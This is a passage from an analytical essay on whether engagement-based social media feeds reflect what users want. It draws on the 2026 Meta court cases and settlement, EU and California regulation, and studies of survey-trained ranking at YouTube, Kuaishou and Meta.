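More documents emerged in a case that New Mexico brought against Meta in 2023. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an August 2022 presentation on late-night use. Over one week, 18.3 percent of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour that Meta's researchers associated with problematic use, and 7.4 percent used the app at hours likely to displace sleep.

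So Meta believed it could recognise some problematic use from behaviour. The time of day is a more promising clue than the length of a session, because few teenagers would plan to be on Instagram at two in the morning before school. Late-night use is a weaker clue in the summer holidays, and the company can't tell from the share of teenagers who are online late which of them would rather have been asleep.

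Other documents concern the product's design. A May 2020 presentation included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and so to less time spent. It also described teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward because the part of the brain responsible for planning and foresight was immature. Three years later, another presentation noted that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". These presentations suggest that Meta's ranking relied most on behaviour when the users were teenagers, even though its own researchers had particular reason to distrust teenagers' behaviour as a guide to what they wanted. This is closer to direct evidence about the ranking than anything else in the findings, but it gives no estimate of how far the ranking departed from what teenagers wanted.

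Arvind Narayanan, who testified for the state as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta usually judged changes with very short experiments. Such tests could easily miss the sudden quitting that Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts. He listed alternatives, such as measuring long-term value and asking users more often what they value.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave the revealed-preference defence when he testified that Instagram had become better at using ranking to understand people's interests and show them matching content. A month earlier, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the product serves any interest well, including an adult's sexual interest in children. In Meta's own tests in 2019, people who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for more such accounts. Béjar's point is separate from compulsion, because the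 system may infer a want correctly and still do great harm by satisfying it.

Lawyers for one side picked these documents out of a huge archive to win a case, which is a reason for some caution. Meta says that such claims misrepresent the facts and that it is confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing products that harmed a young woman. She was 20 and had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine (Janjevic, 2026, *Meta, YouTube found liable in US social media addiction case*). The jury awarded her $3 million, of which Meta was to pay 70 percent and YouTube 30 percent. It then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

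Meta argued that none of the plaintiff's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her difficulties, and pointed to her troubled home life. The law required her to prove only that social media was a "substantial factor", not the main cause. Meta and Google disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. A Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

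The verdict concerns one person, so researchers can't infer from it how many others the same products harmed. It also doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of other features. The plaintiff's lawyers emphasised infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications, all of which a platform could combine with a feed that shows the newest posts first. A jury can blame the whole product without deciding whether she would have been better off with the same endless feed in a different order.

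Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, doubts that the features can be separated. She told Huamani and Schuettler (2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*) that the evidence for each one will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features affect children in combination. She may be right about the harm, but a company that wants to correct its ranking still needs to know which part of it the ranking causes.

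### New Mexico's judgment and its remedies

In the first of two stages in the New Mexico case, a jury decided in March 2026 that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. They counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024.

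The jury's finding that a large number of teenagers did not know what they were choosing is unusually close to a legal ruling on revealed preference. But the figure is round, so it is probably a rough estimate, and nobody observed what these teenagers would have done with better information.

In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, the state's crisis in young people's mental health. He also accepted that the platforms provide a valuable service and that other companies share the blame. One expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. He used a review of earlier research and a 2023 survey, adjusting for the other influences the survey recorded. Such adjustments can't rule out that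 unhappy teenagers turn to social media more, and the estimate covers all social media, with or without a ranked feed.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million. According to Huamani and Schuettler, the order also limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, hides like counts on their accounts by default, requires warnings, and stops Meta from recommending children's accounts to adults. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Meta has said it will appeal.

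The order leaves the feed alone. rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, quotes the key sentence, which grants no relief "relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". Autoplay and infinite scroll also stay. Biedscheid reasoned that competitors use the same features, so restricting Meta alone would harm the company unfairly. He gave a legal reason too. According to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, he wrote that changing autoplay and recommendations would have "clear Section 230 and First Amendment implications". (Section 230 is the American law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.)

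The cap of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, so it mainly affects very heavy users. The top 1 percent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform. Meta may rank by engagement as before for everyone below the cap.

### The federal trial and the $17 billion settlement

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the claims of four went to trial first. Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens* reports that, in opening statements, the states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. Béjar testified that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their well-being. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement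 with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the two sides settled on 26 August, when Mosseri had only begun his testimony.

The settlement covers 47 states and several other jurisdictions. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury never reached a verdict, so the case established no facts about the feed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. About $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge has approved the deal with the 29 states. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) notes that, with a separate Texas agreement, Meta could pay about $18 billion in total. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

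*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the terms for users under 18. By default, they are limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also offer these users a non-personalised feed.

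These limits are defaults set by somebody else, whereas adults in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose their own. A default limit cuts off whatever a teenager would have done after reaching it, whether that was an hour of clips they would regret or a conversation with a friend. The overnight block is easier to defend as a guess about what teenagers would choose for themselves in advance, because people often regret late use.

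The optional feed is the only one of these terms that directly affects ranking, and a teenager has to turn it on. Critics told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal leaves infinite scroll and the default algorithms in place. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and could use it to answer many of the questions that outside researchers can't. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies platforms, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

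Other critics think the deal goes too far. They object that the states obtained concessions that would have failed constitutional review if a law or court had imposed them (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). A company can agree to terms that a government couldn't force on it, so the settlement doesn't resolve whether a legislature may regulate how a feed ranks posts.

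### Findings in Europe

The European Union regulates design more directly, through its Digital Services Act. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke this law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. *EU Says Facebook And Instagram's 'Addictive' Design Is Illegal* (Moon, 2026) reports that the Commission announced in July that the addictive designs of Facebook and Instagram also violate the act.

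Headlines like that one blur the difference between preliminary findings and binding decisions. Under the act, the Commission first sends a company its preliminary findings, and the company can examine the evidence and reply. Only a later decision of non-compliance is binding, and it can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The TikTok finding is preliminary, and it isn't safe to assume that the July announcement about Meta is any more final. The Commission also doesn't have to measure compulsive use to find a breach. It can decide that a company hasn't properly assessed and reduced the risks of its design without knowing how many minutes a day people would rather not have spent.

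### The feed as a mirror

California's law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", which it defines as feeds built from a user's past behaviour, unless a parent consents. Meta sued to challenge these rules in November 2025. An appeals court had ruled that Meta itself had to take part in any challenge to how the rules apply to its feeds, according to Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). TikTok and YouTube also sued.

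On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. The companies had relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects a platform's choices about which content to allow. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Davila agreed that banning posts about self-harm expresses a moral judgement. But a platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, whether or not anyone at the company thinks cats are good. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

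Read literally, the mirror comparison assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. A feed relies on data about behaviour, which reflects a person's interests only to the extent that they do what they want. The word "perceived" allows for the algorithm being wrong about those interests. The law would make little sense without that possibility, because there would be much less reason to ask a parent before switching on a feed that faithfully showed teenagers what they wanted on reflection.

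Unlike a mirror, a recommender also has settings, such as the weight given to each kind of user behaviour. In the earlier example of the brake guide and the car-park arguments, changing one weight reversed the order. Facebook changed the value of an angry-face reaction from five likes to zero. People at the company chose both values, and each choice involved a view about which behaviour should count.

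A defender of the platforms could use this point against Davila, because a choice about what should count looks more like editorial judgement than arithmetic. That alone wouldn't require the law to protect the choice as speech. A company might pick a weight only because it raises revenue, and courts may reasonably treat that differently from an opinion about which posts deserve attention. The platforms also describe their ranking in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When they defend their feeds to the public, they say the ranking shows people what they are interested in, which is close to Davila's mirror, but in court they call it their own expression.

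Davila's ruling is provisional, since he decided only that the companies were unlikely to win. A day later in Santa Fe, Biedscheid cited the First Amendment as a reason not to interfere with Meta's recommendations. The cases differ because Davila was ruling on a statute, while Biedscheid was considering a court order against a single company. Higher courts may still have to decide how much of a feed's ranking counts as speech.

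## Feeds trained on surveys, return visits and stated aims

If engagement is a poor measure of what people want, a feed trained on a better measure should show them different things and leave them better off. Companies have begun to test this on their own users, mostly by adding survey answers to their ranking models' training data.

A new signal's effect on viewing time helps to identify which error it has fixed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, making a feed less moreish shortens visits and makes them more valuable to the user, while finding better content can make visits both longer and more valuable. So a signal that raises both satisfaction and viewing time has probably improved the match between people and videos, while one that raises satisfaction but lowers viewing time has probably removed some compulsive use.

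### Predicting answers that people didn't give

YouTube's main survey measure is "valued watchtime". YouTube explained in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as valued only if they give it four or five. Few viewers answer, so the company trained a model on those ratings to predict how everyone else would respond. It keeps some ratings out of the training data and checks the predictions against them.

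In the earlier example, the predicted watch times were 2 minutes for the brake guide and 6 minutes for the car-park arguments. Suppose the model predicts that 90 percent of the guide's viewing time will earn a high rating, but only 25 percent of the time spent on the arguments. The guide then has 1.8 valued minutes and the arguments have 1.5. With a weight of 0.2 on each minute, the arguments led by 1.80 to 1.50 on ordinary watch time, but the guide leads by 1.46 to 0.90 on valued watchtime.

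Cristos Goodrow gave regret as a reason for the surveys, but each rating covers a single video. If someone gives five stars to each of 40 clips but wishes they had stopped after three, all of that viewing still counts as valued watchtime. Goodrow didn't report how the measure changed people's viewing, but he said that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. This suggests that those videos had been a poor match for most viewers.

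Satisfaction surveys have other weaknesses. Goodrow noted that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and YouTube doesn't want to recommend those. Fortune (2019) reported that viewers can also coordinate to sabotage the scores with dislikes and negative survey answers. YouTube still lists survey answers among its signals, and Search Engine Journal quotes the company's Todd Beaupré as saying that it tries to learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending".

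Surveys give recommender systems very few answers to train on. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, whose app attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5 percent of video views. Viewers click on fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires, so a million views yield fewer than 100 answers. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can choose "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". It appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it.

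In ordinary training, so few survey answers would have almost no influence because clicks and watch times far outnumber them. Li and colleagues reserved a small set of adjustable numbers for learning from the answers, and training on behaviour can't overwrite these numbers. A separate part of the model uses them to predict which of two videos a viewer would find more satisfying. An extra term in the training target then pushes the main ranking to favour the video predicted to be more satisfying.

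The researchers tested the system for seven days in two parts of the platform. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 percent in one and 0.5 percent in the other, while "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent. Watch time also rose, by 0.6 and 0.5 percent, so the improvement seems to have come from better matching.

Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire by comparing the answers with behaviour. People who chose "Satisfied" had engaged with that video more than they usually did, and people who chose "Dissatisfied" had engaged less. This is good evidence that viewers weren't answering at random. But an answer can correct the behavioural record only where it conflicts with that record, and under this check, such a conflict is evidence against the questionnaire.

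Platforms can also use surveys to target content that people find objectionable. *USM* (2024) describes a model on another platform that reduced reports by 1.75 percent, dislikes by 2.57 percent, and the rate at which survey respondents called videos inappropriate by 2.06 percent.

### What Meta's 48.3 percent measures

In January 2026 Meta described a similar system, called the User True Interest Survey, for Facebook's short videos (Reels). Each day Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

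Some groups are more likely than others to see or answer the survey, so Meta weights the responses. If a group made up 20 percent of viewers but only 10 percent of respondents, each of its answers would count double. Weighting can correct for differences the company has recorded, such as age or past activity, but not for a difference in mood between two otherwise similar people, one of whom answers while the other scrolls past.

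Meta reduces the five-point answers to two categories and trains a small model to predict them. The inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do, along with new features describing the video and the user's behaviour and interests. In effect, the survey helps determine how much likes, shares and minutes watched count relative to one another, which someone at the company would otherwise have to decide. The final ranking formula uses the small model's prediction to give videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and to move down those with a low one. Meta also uses the model at an earlier stage, to find candidate videos.

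The widely repeated figure of 48.3 percent is the precision of the rules of thumb that Meta previously used to guess people's interests, meaning the share of videos the rules classed as matches that survey respondents agreed were matches. The new model's precision is 63.2 percent. Recall, the share of true matches that the system identifies, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Accuracy, the share of all videos it classifies correctly, rose from 59.5 to 71.5 percent.

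Together, these figures imply that about 39 percent of the surveyed videos counted as matches. For every 1,000 videos, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Classed as a match, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Classed as a match, but the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

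The earlier rules were slightly less accurate than a rule that called every video a mismatch, which would have been right about 61 percent of the time.

Social Media Today reported that the "alignment with true user interests" of Meta's recommendations rose from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent. But this compares the precision of the old rules with the accuracy of the new model, which are different measures, and neither figure measures how well the feed as a whole served people. Meta was scoring guesses about people's interests, not asking them whether they wished they had watched less, so the 48.3 percent doesn't mean that half of their engagement was unwanted.

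The better evidence comes from a randomised test with more than 10 million users, in which high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. Meta says people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. The survey therefore changed what the feed showed, and the improved ratings support the view that the earlier ranking had not matched what some users wanted.

But total engagement also rose, by 5.2 percent, as one would expect if the main error had been showing generic clips to people with specific tastes. The increase is no evidence that the new ranking reduced compulsive use, although better matching could have hidden a small reduction.

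Part of the problem is the survey question, because people can say a video "matches my interests" without being glad they watched it. A man who loves repairing old radios could truthfully give a 5 to his ninth radio video at one in the morning while wishing he were asleep. The feed would then rank a tenth radio video higher because of his answer.

The way Meta judges success is another obstacle. It reports that every deployed use of the model improved its most important measures of retention, meaning how reliably people come back. A company that keeps only changes that raise engagement or retention will reject any that work by helping people leave, even if those people are grateful.

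### Asking people whether they will return

In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper, another group of Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) designed a survey question to predict retention. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The question could appear after any recommended video, including one the person had skipped.

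The researchers also ran separate surveys asking Meta's interest question and "Was this video worth your time?" They built models to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The basic model used 28 days of past activity, that day's behaviour, and details of the user and the video. The table shows how often the predictions were right when they added each survey answer to the basic model.

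| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning produced a significant improvement, of five percentage points. That is a large gain from one answer about one video, but the researchers had asked people to forecast almost exactly what the model was meant to predict.

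Someone who checks an app every morning and wishes they didn't can also truthfully say they are very likely to return tomorrow, so a forecast doesn't show that they endorse the habit. Participants in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues predicted their use fairly accurately, even though many wanted to use their phones less.

Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to measuring whether people are glad they watched, but it didn't improve predictions of next-day return. That doesn't rule out worthwhile videos bringing people back over time, because one video is a small part of a person's experience and the basic model already used a month of behaviour. Still, a company that chose its survey questions by how well they predict retention would drop this one.

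Bakhshi and colleagues then used the answers in ranking. A simple model estimated the probability that a user would answer positively about each video. They boosted videos above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38, and left the rest alone because the predictions were too uncertain.

In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect. Complaints changed much more, with reports falling by 1.4 percent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 percent. The ranking seems to have removed some videos that people actively disliked, which was an improvement but barely affected how often they came back.

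The researchers acknowledge that a two-week experiment can't establish long-term value to users. They also point out that questions about single videos don't cover the whole session, and suggest surveying people about entire sessions in future.

### When a return visit shows value

Return visits can reasonably be treated as evidence of value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so returning is a considered choice, unlike watching one more clip. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues proposed using the probability of return as a proxy for long-term satisfaction.

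Even in that model, a return shows only that a visit is worth something. In the earlier example, making the feed more moreish cut the value of a visit from 5 to 1, but the user kept coming. Only users with a better use for their time would have left, so retention is more informative across a large and varied group of users than for any one of them.

The model also leaves out habit, and opening the app may be habitual. After Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to cut back, the effect of their lighter use was still visible four to six weeks later. A 14-day test is much too short to separate habit from value, and next-day returns are measured even sooner.

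A return after a long break is better evidence, because the habit has had time to fade. An experimenter could randomly assign people to one of two feeds for several months, pay everyone to take six weeks off, and then see which group came back without a notification. If those who returned also turned down a time limit offered for free, it would be fairly safe to conclude that they valued the app and were content with how much they used it.

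Even a user's return after a break wouldn't settle whether the app had made their life better. A student who opens Instagram because her friends make their weekend plans there would return after any break, but she might still prefer that nobody had it.

### Enrichment and temptation

A feed could instead try to estimate the pull of an item separately from its value. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is what the person gets from it, by whatever standard they would like to optimise. Temptation is its immediate appeal, apart from that value. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two:

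choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ is the weight a person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something off the platform, such as sleep, study or another app.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and a video site could show three things. The table uses invented scores and also includes two alternatives off the site.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
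|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour historical film | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science programme | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Clip compilation | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Off the site: online gambling | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Off the site: exam revision | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If the alternative is gambling, recommending the film does no good, because the person will gamble instead. The science programme is the best choice, with an enrichment of 5. Adding the clips to the same screen would reduce the enrichment to 1, since the person would pick them. If the alternative is revision, all three videos would draw the person away from something better, so the site would do best to recommend nothing.

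One of the researchers had a similar experience with *Lawrence of Arabia*, the first DVD they ordered from Netflix. They returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

A site can't know exactly what alternative a person has at any moment, so it has to work with probabilities:

expected enrichment = P(user picks the item) × item's enrichment + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternatives

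Anwar and colleagues prove that if the site knows everything except which alternative is available, its best strategy is to show the item with the highest expected enrichment each time, so the site doesn't need to plan several recommendations ahead.

To estimate the scores, the site needs records of what it showed, what people chose and how they rated their choices afterwards. The main assumption is that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. If people choose an item more often than their ratings would suggest, the model attributes the difference to temptation. The site can therefore use the ratings to separate enrichment from temptation, which it couldn't do with clicks alone.

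The site can see when someone leaves but not what they do next, so the method also requires a survey about the value of people's other activities. None of the survey questions from YouTube, Kuaishou or Meta described above covers what the viewer would otherwise have done.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the scores from data. When the platform's content was better than the alternatives, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings, because it kept users away from those worse alternatives. So a feed that promotes only worthy content can do less good than one that follows engagement.

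A second test used films and ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people chose or ignored, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and treated their estimates as the truth when simulating what users would watch. Their method again did better than ranking by clicks or ratings. But the simulated viewers behaved as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show that real people would benefit.

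The model is meant for sites like YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch. Anwar and colleagues say it applies less well to X or Instagram, where showing someone a post almost guarantees they will consume it. On such feeds, recommending something tempting may differ little from making the person's choice for them.

### Users who train their feeds

People can also correct a feed by changing what they click on. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this, using a music player built for the study. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, each of whom listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

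Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time. Some may have taken this as a request to press the buttons. But the researchers had also told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group behaved differently on almost every measure, although that message didn't include instructions on which buttons to use. Because the songs were random, the experiment doesn't show whether people's efforts would have improved their recommendations.

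Nearly half of the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so as not to get too many of them. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Someone who skips a guilty pleasure to keep it out of their feed is acting on a reflective preference, so the skip is better evidence of what they want than an impulsive click. But the system can't distinguish that skip from one made out of boredom. People may also change their behaviour once they learn how the feed works, so a model trained on old clicks could be wrong about new ones.

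Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. A like on a little-known author's video may be meant to help the author rather than to get more videos like it.

Training a feed also takes foresight. Take the earlier example of the listener who wants calm music at work but is tempted by a distracting singer. When most other users' behaviour favours the singer, Shirali proves that refusing the singer is worthwhile only if the listener looks far enough ahead:

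horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

The horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead the listener plans. With a horizon of 5, the listener gives the next recommendation 80 percent of the weight of the current one. Suppose calm music is worth 10 and, as before, choosing the singer leads to ten songs and choosing calm music leads to four. The table shows the horizon the listener needs, with and without a "not interested" button. Pressing it is worth −0.5 to them.

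| Value of the singer | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.9 |

The listener has to look further ahead when the tempting option is closer to the preferred one. Less is at stake in each of these recommendations, but small losses can add up over months.

Each recommendation the listener accepts starts a run of four to ten songs, so a horizon of 10 can mean planning several hours of listening ahead. Even this assumes that users know exactly what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm interprets their refusals correctly. A real feed may take many more refusals to change. In the 2020 experiment, people preparing for the payment period cut back only about an eighth as much as full foresight would have predicted. People who give the future so little weight are probably the least likely to train the feed, even though they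 probably need its help most.

Some platforms give users an easy way to signal what they want to see. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) describes "Show More" and "Show Less" options that temporarily raise or lower the ranking scores of a video and others like it. A user who wants a lasting change may have to keep using them.

Buttons such as "Show Less" let people ask for fewer videos of a particular kind, but not for less time watching, which was also a common wish in the SwitchTube survey. A written instruction such as "nothing after eleven on weeknights" would give the feed a record of the person's plan, which its engagement data lacks. Like any stated preference, the instruction might describe only an ideal, but if the person cancelled it every night at eleven, the feed would soon have evidence of that.
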